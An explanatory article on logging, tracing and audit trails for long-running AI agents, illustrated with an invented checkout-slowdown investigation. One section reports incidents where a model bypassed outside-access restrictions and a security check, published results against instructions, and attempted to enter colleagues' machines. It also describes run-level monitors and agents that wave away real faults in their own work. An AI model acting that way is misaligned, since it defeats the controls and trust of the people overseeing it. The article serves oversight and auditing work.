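# Observability and investigation trails for long-running AI agents

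## Why a reviewer needs more than the final answer

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Agents now spend hours or days on a single assignment, such as writing software, running experiments or searching company records, and their final report may be only a few sentences long. Observability is how well a person can work out what the agent did and why from the records of its work. An investigation trail organizes those records so that a reviewer can follow the agent's questions, evidence, rejected alternatives and conclusions. Without a trail, the reviewer has little evidence for judging the report, because a sound report and an unsound one can read the same.

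### How a run works

The model only produces text. Software called a harness assembles the model's input, executes its tool calls and stores its records. A tool call is one request by the model to act or look something up, for example to run a program or open a file. A run is everything the agent does on one assignment, from the instruction to the final report.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, the complete text that the model receives. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the working folder and, last, the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the cycle, or requests a tool call. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This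 can go on for hundreds of calls. By the end the agent may have changed many files, and Bolin notes that these changes are often the main output, while the closing message may only announce that the work is complete.

In this invented example, a web shop's checkout used to respond in under a second but has taken about four seconds since last week. One evening, an engineer asks an agent to find the cause and propose a fix without changing the live shop. The agent can search the shop's logs, read its code, query a copy of the database and run load tests on a test system. It makes 200 tool calls overnight and leaves a short report, concluding that a database query added in Thursday's release searches the entire order table, that an index would fix this, that the index brought the test system back under a second, and that the payment provider is not involved.

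All of that is plausible, but the engineer cannot tell from the report how the agent excluded the payment provider, how much data the test system held, or whether the agent looked for other causes after finding one that fitted.

The model may not be able to answer a reviewer's questions, because a night's work can produce more text than it can take in. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text one query can hold, including both input and output. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces the prompt with a shorter list of items that represents the earlier conversation, a process called compaction. In an early version, as Bolin recounts, the user started compaction by hand and the model wrote a summary in ordinary language. By January 2026 it ran automatically, and the shortened list included an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding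 of the earlier conversation but that a reviewer cannot read.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also used context resets. The harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff of the current state and the next steps. People can read the handoff, but the new agent starts with only what the previous agent wrote in it.

Suppose that in the invented run the agent checks the payment provider at 8 p.m. by looking at response times from a single quiet hour. Around midnight the harness condenses the conversation, and only the phrase "payment provider ruled out" remains in the prompt. The model relies on that phrase for the rest of the night, and its report never mentions that the check covered only one quiet hour. The engineer can find that out only if the harness saved the original tool call and its result somewhere else, so the agent's working memory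 cannot serve as the record of its work.

### Logging, monitoring, observability and auditing

The terms logging, monitoring, observability and auditing overlap in everyday use, and vendors add to the confusion. Logging records events as they happen, for example that at 20:04 the agent queried the payment logs for the hour from three to four. Monitoring watches for problems that somebody anticipated, for instance with an alarm that goes off when the agent tries to write to the live shop. Observability covers questions that nobody anticipated, such as why the agent stopped investigating the payment provider. Auditing checks the record against rules, for example to see whether the agent stayed out of the live shop and whether it opened customers' personal data without permission.

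Log lines alone do not give observability. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, calls for records of every model query, tool call, memory access and branching decision, with links from each action to whatever caused it. The engineer needs those links to trace the phrase in the midnight summary back to the query at 20:04, because the log contains thousands of other lines.

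Conventional monitoring records a program's inputs and outputs but not what happens inside it. *Traccia* (2026) argues that this fails for agents, whose output varies from one run to the next and whose internal state keeps changing. *AgentTrace* (2026) makes a similar argument about security and auditing tools, which assume predictable procedures or a limited set of possible actions. Both papers present their own tracking tools, which is a reason for some caution about their criticism of older ones, but the argument holds up. The agent in the checkout example drew a conclusion from too little data, but it did nothing slow, expensive or forbidden, so an alarm on response time or cost would not have gone off at any point that night.

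The tracing products that developers use for agents also leave a gap, because they typically cover a single application, as *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out. The agent's trace would contain the query it sent to the shop's database. The database may keep a separate log of the same query, and an auditor who wants to know what happened across the company has to join the two.

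A customer service agent can issue a correct refund to the right person without verifying the customer's identity. The refund looks fine in the accounts, so a reviewer has to read the conversation to find the breach. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated airline conversations and checked the full record of each one for breaches of four rules, including the requirement to verify identity. They used a language model to judge the breaches, which they list as a limitation of the study.

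### Why length matters

Suppose a run has *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The probability that every step is right is then *p*^*n*. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete about 37% of 100-step runs without a mistake (0.99^100). For the 200 steps of the invented overnight run, the figure falls to 13%, and the agent would have to get about 99.65% of its steps right to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake.

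This simplification is far too pessimistic in one respect, because agents correct themselves. When a program crashes, the harness puts the error message into the prompt and the model tries again. If an agent finds and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the share of steps with a lasting mistake falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a clean run of 100 steps rises to about 90%. Many mistakes also don't affect the conclusion. However, assuming that steps are independent makes the estimate too optimistic, because once a mistaken conclusion such as "payment provider ruled out" is in the prompt, every later step builds on it.

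So what matters is the share of its mistakes that an agent notices, and this will vary by type of mistake. An agent is more likely to notice a crash than an unrepresentative hour of data, because only the crash produces a signal. The evaluation organisation METR observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

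Agents are also poor judges of their own finished work. An engineer at Anthropic found that they tend to praise it confidently even when a human observer can see that it is mediocre. In one trial, the engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program that let people build and play retro video games. The program opened properly and looked roughly as expected, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. The link between the characters' definitions and the code that runs the game was broken, and nothing visible pointed to the fault. A more elaborate set-up, with one agent planning and another testing the program by clicking through it, produced a working game at more than twenty times the cost. The testing agent itself needed several rounds of adjustment, because in early runs it identified real faults, then talked itself out of them and approved the work.

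According to the same post, the next model, Opus 4.6, could handle more of this without a separate tester. Gains in consistency have been smaller, at least on the tests that Rabanser and colleagues ran. The researchers gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each. If an agent solves a task in a share *q* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*q* − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, so a good report last week is weak evidence that today's report is good.

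The engineer could ask the agent how sure it is, and Rabanser and colleagues tested this too. In recent models, stated confidence matches average success rates noticeably better than it did in earlier ones. But on GAIA, a set of 165 general research and file-handling tasks, it has not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it has become worse. The study is narrow, covering two sets of tasks with one harness design for each, but its results don't support accepting a report because it sounds certain.

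Agents' assignments are also getting longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often agents complete its research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These hours measure human work, and the agent's running time may be quite different. The rates also vary widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could account for part of the rise.

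About two in three of the longer tasks did not end in unaided success, and these are at least as interesting to a reviewer as the successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human work to correct. No one can solve this by watching the agents work, because each OpenAI researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, according to Infobae.

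### What OpenAI found in its own long runs

Besides making honest mistakes, an agent can reach a good result by a route that its user would have forbidden. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, OpenAI saw behaviour that its tests before release had not caught.

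In one case the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent about an hour getting around restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A reviewer who received only the final result would have seen a better training method and no reason for concern.

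In another run, the model tried to obtain successful but private solutions that other systems had already submitted for the same problem. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable by itself while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Most safety controls for AI assistants block a single action, allow it or refer it to the user, so they don't assess where a long sequence is heading. In this run, the evidence was in the model's comments to the user and in its reasoning trace (the text a model writes before it answers or acts), where it stated openly that it was circumventing the check.

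OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions better, since its models had grown worse at remembering them in long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users a better view of long sessions and the model's actions in them.

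OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company said everything they missed was of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

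This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI does not give the number of situations, the share of actions caught or the rate of false alarms, although it acknowledges that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has been working to reduce unnecessary interruptions. All the situations came from failures it already knew about. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the model does not necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, because of randomness and because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environment perfectly. If the action does not recur, the safeguards may therefore not be the reason. The "low severity" label is also debatable, since the misses included an unsuccessful attempt to enter other employees' machines and a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

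### Who reads the trail

The user reads the trail while the run is still going. In the invented example, the engineer has a few minutes at ten in the evening and wants to know what the agent is pursuing, what it has found so far and whether to redirect it. A short, current account is enough if the engineer can step in or has set checkpoints where the agent stops for review.

The reviewer, who may be the same engineer in a different role, reads the report the next morning and has to decide whether to accept the result. The reviewer needs to see the evidence behind each conclusion and the alternatives the agent rejected, in a form that takes far less time to check than repeating the night's work. For example, seeing that "payment provider ruled out" was based on one hour of data would be enough for the reviewer to send the report back.

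An investigator starts work after a failure. Suppose the shop adds the index and the checkout stalls again on Saturday afternoon, when the payment provider is busy. Someone has to find the step where the run went wrong, perhaps weeks later, as others had to after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. A summary written for the evening or the morning may leave out that step, so the investigator needs the original records, including the ones that looked unimportant at the time.

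## Recording what an agent did

The harness must produce the records an investigator relies on, because every prompt and tool result passes through it. A log written by the model would contain only the model's account of its own work. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) therefore have the harness write each record to a store that the agent cannot modify. They define an audit point for each way information moves during a run, such as from a tool result into the prompt, from a long conversation into a summary, or from one agent to another.

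### What the harness can save

Before each model call, a thorough harness saves the complete prompt, along with the model's name, the version of the instructions and settings such as the maximum reply length. After the call, it adds the reply, the time, the amount of text processed and the name of the model that produced the reply, which can differ from the one requested. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness checks that the agent is allowed to make it, runs it and saves the arguments and result.

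A model's output can depend on more than the complete prompt, because model servers save time by keeping intermediate calculations from earlier in a conversation. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of openly available models, in which stored calculations from an abandoned part of a conversation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the discarded text was absent from the request. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every failure. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a conversation open after an aborted turn. It is a reason to record which server session handled each call, where the server reveals that, though not to distrust every saved prompt.

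### Spans, parents and subagents

At the start of a run, the harness generates a long random number, the trace ID, and writes it into every record of that run. For each operation, it opens a record called a span, with a start time and another random number, the span ID. It copies the enclosing operation's span ID into the span's parent field, and adds the end time and outcome when the operation ends. Software can later use the parent fields to arrange the spans into a tree, even if they come from several machines.

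Part of the tree for the invented checkout run might look like this:

```
invoke_agent checkout-investigator      19:30 to 06:10
    chat model-a                        20:03
    execute_tool query_payment_logs     20:04
        tools/call (log server)         20:04
    chat model-a                        20:05
    invoke_agent database-checker       21:15
        chat model-a                    21:15
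        execute_tool run_query          21:16
```

The model call at 20:03 and the query at 20:04 appear side by side because the model call ended before the query began. The tool call has a separate ID. This ID appears in both the model's message and the tool's result, which shows that the model requested the query.

A main agent may give part of the job to a subagent, such as a database checker, which it starts with a separate prompt. The observability company Honeycomb tells developers to give each agent its own name and to have the delegating agent write the span for the handoff. The subagent then writes the spans for its own model and tool calls in the same trace. If it started a new trace, an engineer would find two records with nothing to connect them.

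The operation names in the tree come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common trace formats so that different companies' tools can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the fields for an agent's span. It requires the operation type and the model's provider, requires the names of the agent and the model when they are available, and recommends token counts (the amount of text processed). The messages to the model, its replies, its instructions and the descriptions of its tools are optional, and developers have to switch them on. A trace can therefore follow the convention and show when the agent called the model, how long each call took and how much text it involved, without including what the model read or wrote.

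OpenTelemetry still classifies its generative AI (GenAI) conventions as in development. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not issued an official release there by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five consecutive versions. One of them renamed the field for the model's provider, so an investigator who searches older traces under the new name will find nothing.

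### Carrying a trace into outside tools

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to data and software. The program that offers the tools, called an MCP server, may belong to another department or company. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), in the specification of 28 July 2026, reserves three metadata fields for trace information. The `traceparent` field identifies the trace and the span that made the request, `tracestate` holds extra data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` passes on other labels, such as a project number.

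The specification's example of a `traceparent` value is `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`. The 00 at the start is the format version, the next 32 characters are the trace ID, and the 16 after that are the ID of the calling span. The 01 at the end means that the caller may have recorded this trace. This flag is useful because many systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money.

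When the example shop's log server receives a request with this field, it can open its own span under the same trace ID and record the agent's span as its parent. The engineer then sees the query and the server's handling of it in one tree, without matching two logs by hand. A software package on pkg.go.dev (2026) already writes and reads the fields this way.

Some developers used these fields before the specification mentioned them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal behind the change fixes the names because developers might otherwise choose different ones and break the link. *Key Changes* (2026) lists this as a minor change, but the same revision makes the fields more useful by removing sessions from the protocol. A server can no longer assume that two requests over one connection belong together. After a broken connection, the client has to send its request again under a new request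 ID, and without a common trace a repeated query can look like two separate decisions. The revision also phases out MCP's own logging feature and names OpenTelemetry as a replacement.

The trace fields are optional, and a server that ignores them leaves a gap in the trace. They also don't prove who sent a request, because anyone can copy a trace ID. The specification warns that a client's name is self-reported too and unsuitable for security decisions.

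### One span from the checkout run

The table shows a span for the query at 20:04 in the invented run. Its last column compares the span with OpenTelemetry's tables for agent spans as they were before the move to the new repository.

| Field | Value in the invented span | OpenTelemetry's agent tables |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20:04:11 to 20:04:13 | Part of every span |
| Trace and span | Trace 7c1e, span b2d4 | Part of every span |
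| Parent | Span a0f1, the main agent's investigation | Part of every span |
| Model and prompt version | Model A; shop instructions, version 14 | Model yes, prompt version no |
| Input as the model saw it | The 31 messages of the 20:03 prompt, in order | Optional |
| Tool arguments | Payment logs, 15:00 to 16:00, all columns | Optional, as part of the messages |
| Result | 412 payments, median response 0.3 seconds | Optional, as part of the messages |
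| Permission relied on | Read access to the payment logs for this run, granted by the engineer at 19:28 | No field |
| Files changed | New file payments_1500.csv in the agent's working folder | No field |

An investigator can see from this span that the agent looked at a single hour. If the span had only the mandatory fields, it would show only that an operation took two seconds and succeeded.

### What ordinary traces omit

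Compaction can remove the text that a reviewer needs. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which it preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints, meaning instructions such as not to touch the live shop. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them. An ordinary trace has no entry for compaction. Shah and Kathrotia propose adding one that lists which constraints and identifiers survived and where to find the full original. Simple software can check whether an order number is still there, but only a model can judge whether a paraphrased constraint still means the same, and that model can make mistakes or be manipulated by instructions hidden in the text.

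Traces also tend to omit what gave the agent permission to act. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks sequences of events against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for rules that depended on earlier events, the program could only flag risky types of action. A useful entry records the person or rule that gave permission, the scope of that permission and how often the agent has already used it, because approval to run one query is not approval to run fifty. It should also record whether the harness enforced the rule or the model had only read it. In another study, 84–96% of the security rules in the instruction files had no matching control in the harness.

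People also change the course of a run. Suppose the invented shop's engineer tells the agent at ten in the evening to concentrate on the database, then changes a setting on the test system by hand an hour later. An investigator who doesn't know about the message may blame the agent for never returning to the payment provider. If the harness finds changed files by comparing the system before and after, it will record the engineer's edit as the agent's. The message appears in the next prompt, but manual edits, interruptions and approval clicks need separate records.

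### The five conditions of Auditable Agents

Even if a harness records all of this, an auditor could still be unable to reach a verdict. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for a verdict that can withstand a challenge, and argues that each can fail while the others hold. The example span meets some of these conditions.

Action recoverability requires a record to include the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and detail separately, as the share of actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields preserved for each. The span does well on both measures. If the shop had left out the optional fields, the query would still count as recorded, but nobody could tell which hour it covered.

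Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases around an action, including retries, approvals and handoffs, so a single span cannot satisfy it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version and a person has approved the revised one. If the record contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied with the check or bypassed it. The record of the checkout run would need to include at least the midnight compaction. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded, and suggest that the harness may have to mark the start and end of each phase.

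Policy checkability means that software can decide from the record whether the agent obeyed a rule, and "undecidable" is a possible answer. Suppose one rule forbids changes to the live shop and another forbids copying customers' personal data without approval. The span shows that this query obeyed the first rule, because it records read access and lists the one new file. The second rule is undecidable because the span doesn't record what kinds of data the file contains, and the harness may delete the working folder after the run, so the file may not be available to check. Nian and colleagues prove that when every relevant record lacks a field that a rule depends on, the rule stays undecidable however many events the log contains. A company should therefore write its rules before it decides what to log.

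The span also satisfies responsibility attribution, which requires a record of the whole chain from the user through the agent and its tools to the outside service. An auditor can identify the engineer, the agent and the tool from it. If the subagent had made the query without a link to its parent, the auditor would see that the subagent ran it but not who had asked for it.

The span fails on evidence integrity, because nothing in it would reveal a later alteration. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale from 0 to 3:

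- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: digital signatures allow outsiders to verify entries without relying on the original system.

Of the existing approaches that they compare, only two have tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

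The paper's other evidence that today's agents fall short is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, mostly tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper infers that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not measure the records themselves.

There is stronger evidence that better recording is practical. Aegis, a program that shares authors with the paper, intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model call typically takes one to thirty seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and misjudged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it records the immediate executor of an action more reliably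 than the full chain of delegation.

Reconstructing an agent's actions afterwards works far less well than recording them at the time. Nian and colleagues report on a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words to let an auditor with the right key identify which agent wrote each passage. With all the agents' names removed, the method identified the right agent in only 21.5–24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

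Even if the shop met all five conditions, the agent's conclusion about the payment provider would be no better supported. The conditions help an auditor determine what the agent did and whether it was authorized to do it. Whether one quiet hour justifies the words "ruled out" depends on how the trail connects conclusions to evidence.

### How a hash chain reveals alterations

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, a change of one character produces a completely different one, and constructing a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each record includes the fingerprint of the record before it. Here are three records from the invented run, with made-up and shortened fingerprints:

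| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, 20:04 | Payment logs, 15:00 to 16:00, no delays | none | 4f1a |
| Conclusion, 20:05 | Payment provider ruled out | 4f1a | b83e |
| Compaction, 00:02 | Summary replaces the conversation | b83e | 27d9 |

Suppose somebody wants the check to look more thorough and edits the query record to cover the whole day. The record's fingerprint is now 9c07, but the conclusion record still contains 4f1a, and the mismatch reveals the edit. To hide it, the forger has to put 9c07 into the conclusion record. That gives the conclusion record a new fingerprint, so the forger has to update the compaction record as well.

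Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do this in seconds. The protection therefore depends on keeping a copy of the last fingerprint, 27d9, somewhere the forger cannot reach, such as with an outside auditor. The copy also shows whether someone has deleted records from the end, which the shortened chain alone would not. With digital signatures, the forger would need the secret key too.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the record is complete. If a faulty harness had recorded "the whole day" at 20:04, the chain would have preserved the false entry. If the harness had never recorded the query, the chain would begin with the conclusion and every fingerprint would still match. Shah and Kathrotia assume an honest harness and an operator who cannot rewrite the store, and they acknowledge that actions through channels the harness doesn't log remain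 an open problem. An independent record, such as the log server's own list of queries, can expose some of these omissions.

An accurate log entry can also contain misleading text. In the replay study of agent logs, a single planted line about where some content had come from defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only tool results that matched calls the harness had issued closed that loophole.

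### Storage, personal data and secrets

Each prompt repeats the conversation so far, so storing the complete prompt for every call saves the same text many times. If each of *n* calls adds *d* tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the stored prompts total *d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 200 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, that is about 20 million tokens, or roughly 80 megabytes of text. Compaction would reduce this total. The harness can reduce it further, to about 200,000 tokens or less than one megabyte, by storing each message once and saving only the order of the messages for each call. Storage is therefore a small problem for text, though it can become a large one if the record includes screenshots and copies of databases.

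Privacy is harder to deal with. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, and the invented query copied every column of the payment logs. Passwords and access keys can end up in tool arguments, command output and error messages. A full trace gathers material from every system the agent used, so it may be more sensitive than any one of them.

Removing a secret from a record after the harness has written it would break the hash chain. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping sensitive text in a separate store, encrypted or with restricted access, and putting only its fingerprint in the chained record. A company can then delete the text without breaking the chain. Ordinary fingerprints are not safe for short items such as phone numbers, because an attacker can try every possible number until one matches. A keyed fingerprint prevents this because nobody can compute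 it without a secret key.

The retention period for records has to be a compromise, because an investigator may need them weeks or months later, while data protection law limits how long a company may hold personal data. Compromise is harder when an agent's memory lasts from one run to the next. Shah and Kathrotia say that if something from a run enters that memory, the company has to keep the original conversation for as long as the memory exists, or nobody can trace where the memory came from.

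### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets record-keeping and oversight duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on the market. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention prompts, tool arguments or hash chains for other systems, so the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must work out which records the system's purpose requires.

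Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organizations that use the system. Each must keep only the logs under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. When a run involves several companies, each may hold one part of the trace, and none of these articles requires a common trace ID to join the parts.

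Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and logs alone do not meet this requirement. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context, but Article 14 does not require a person to approve every step. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

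These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act has no separate category for agents, so coverage depends on what an agent is used for. The invented checkout agent would most likely fall outside the high-risk rules, regardless of how long it runs or how many tools it has. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under them. The Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, but not systems that profile people. A company that assigns a general-purpose agent a high-risk job can also acquire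 the duties of a provider. If the shop told its checkout agent to screen job applicants, logging would become a legal requirement rather than an engineering choice.

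## Connecting conclusions to the evidence behind them

A trace lists operations in the order they happened, whereas a reviewer usually starts from a sentence in the final report. In the invented checkout run, the engineer wants to know what supports the claim that the payment provider is not involved. Searching the trace for "payment" returns every query, code file and message containing that word, including each prompt that repeats the midnight summary. The query at 20:04 is among the results, but no field in its span records the conclusion the agent drew from it, so even a complete log can be of little use to the engineer.

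*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) sets out what a reviewer needs to know about a claim: what supports it, which file or output contains the evidence, which action produced that evidence, and whether anything checked it. With an ordinary log, the reviewer has to work out these connections by hand, which takes more effort as runs get longer.

### How LEDGER turns a run into a graph

LEDGER is a program that runs beside an agent and arranges the agent's records as a graph, a set of items (nodes) with labelled links (edges) between them. The prototype works with Codex, which can notify other programs when a session starts, when the user sends a message, before and after a tool call, when the agent asks for permission, and when the agent stops. LEDGER saves these notifications and copies the session's transcript. Some tool calls trigger no notification, so LEDGER relies on the transcript to reconstruct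 the full session.

The graph has three layers. The lowest contains a Trace Record for each message, tool call, result or other event, and each record links to the original line in the transcript. In the middle layer, Evidence Nodes group records that belong together, such as a command and its output. Some Evidence Nodes represent actions and others represent artifacts, which are objects a reviewer can open afterwards, such as a file, a plot or a patch (a set of code changes). In the top layer, Workflow Nodes group the Evidence Nodes into phases of work: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim.

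Six types of edge connect the nodes. The examples here come from the invented checkout run:

| Edge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the conditions for later work | The ban on changing the live shop frames the plan |
| uses | An action takes something as input | A load test uses the test database |
| produces | An action creates or changes something | The load test produces a results file |
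| informs | A result shapes a later step | Reading the new code informs the choice of query to examine |
| checked_by | A test checks a change or result | The index is checked by the load test |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or decision | The test result supports the claim about response time |

A reviewer can follow "supports" edges back from a decision to the findings behind it, and "uses" and "produces" edges back from a plot to the source data. A repair appears as a failed command, a patch and a second attempt, not as a category of its own. A change with no "checked_by" edge may never have been tested.

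Ordinary software extracts LEDGER's Trace Records by fixed rules, but a language model called the tracer agent builds the graph's upper layers and chooses its edges. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The dashboard therefore lets reviewers open the original records and the tracer agent's own calls, which helps them tell a mistake by the working agent from a mistake in the graph.

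### What LEDGER's two examples show

Both examples are Codex sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent had to clean hourly air-quality data and describe the typical daily pattern of each main pollutant. Its first script crashed because a required software package was not installed. The graph linked the crash to the patches, the successful second run and the checks on the output. A reviewer could trace the final claim back through the report, tables and plot to the script that made them. A table of missing measurements appeared beside the results, so the reviewer could also judge whether there was enough data.

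In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how the library's existing functions handle missing points, added a safeguard, wrote a test for it and ran the tests again. The finished code contains a single function, and the agent reports one passing test run in its closing message. But the graph records the two stages separately, so a reviewer can see which test covered which behaviour.

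Kim and colleagues report no test with reviewers, so there is no evidence yet that the graph helps people find mistakes or saves them time. They also leave to future work whether LEDGER would build the same graph if run twice on the same session. Both agents completed their tasks, so the examples show how to confirm sound work but give little indication of whether a reviewer would catch an unsound conclusion.

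### A graph for the checkout run

None of LEDGER's edge types means "contradicts", and marking missing support is on its developers' list of future work. This graph of the invented run includes both:

```
CLAIM A   Thursday's query searches the entire order table
    supported by      code change in Thursday's release     20:41
    supported by      query plan from the database copy     21:16

CLAIM B   An index would fix the live checkout
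    supported by      load test with 40,000 orders          04:12
    planned check     load test with all 2 million orders   no record

REJECTED  The payment provider causes the delay
    evidence against  payment logs, 15:00 to 16:00          20:04
    evidence for      none recorded
```

The engineer can check claim A in two clicks. The code change contains the new query, and the query plan, which is the database's description of how it will carry out a query, confirms that the new query reads every order. For claim B, the engineer sees that the agent wrote at 03:30 that it would repeat the load test with all the orders, but no later tool call matches that plan. The engineer now knows to run that test before adding the index.

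The rejected hypothesis is harder to assess because nothing is missing from its part of the graph. The link leads to a real query, and the result does count against the payment provider. The engineer has to open the record, notice that it covers only one hour and know that the shop is quiet at that time. Software can find a missing link but can't distinguish a weak link from a strong one by looking at the graph. The graph shows a gap under claim B only because the agent wrote down its plan to run the larger test. If the agent had not thought of that test, the graph would show claim B with one supporting test and no gap.

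This limits what simple measures of traceability can reveal. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes measuring provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path to their sources. If a path counts as complete once it reaches a recorded result, coverage in the checkout graph is 100%. The paper also proposes measuring the minutes an expert needs to verify each claim, and estimating that time automatically from the number of steps and sources in the path. By that estimate, the conclusion about the payment provider is the easiest of the three to check, because its path has one step and one source.

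### What a useful investigation trail holds

The gaps in the checkout graph suggest what a trail should contain besides the agent's successful steps. The entries in this table are invented too:

| Content | Entry for the checkout run |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the checkout slow from under one second to about four? |
| Evidence for the conclusion | The new query reads the entire order table |
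| Evidence against it | Eleven checkouts were slow on Wednesday, before the release |
| Rejected alternative and reason | Payment provider: no delays in one hour of logs |
| Failed attempt | At 02:50 the full order table did not fit on the test system |
| Uncertainty | Effect of the index on two million orders unknown |
| Change of mind | The agent suspected the discount codes until it read the code change at 20:41 |
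| Not checked | Payment logs for all other hours; load test with all orders |

The failed attempt explains why the agent tested the index with only 40,000 orders. Failed attempts also affect how strongly a successful one supports a conclusion. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent statistical tests on data with no real effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A report that mentions only a positive test makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

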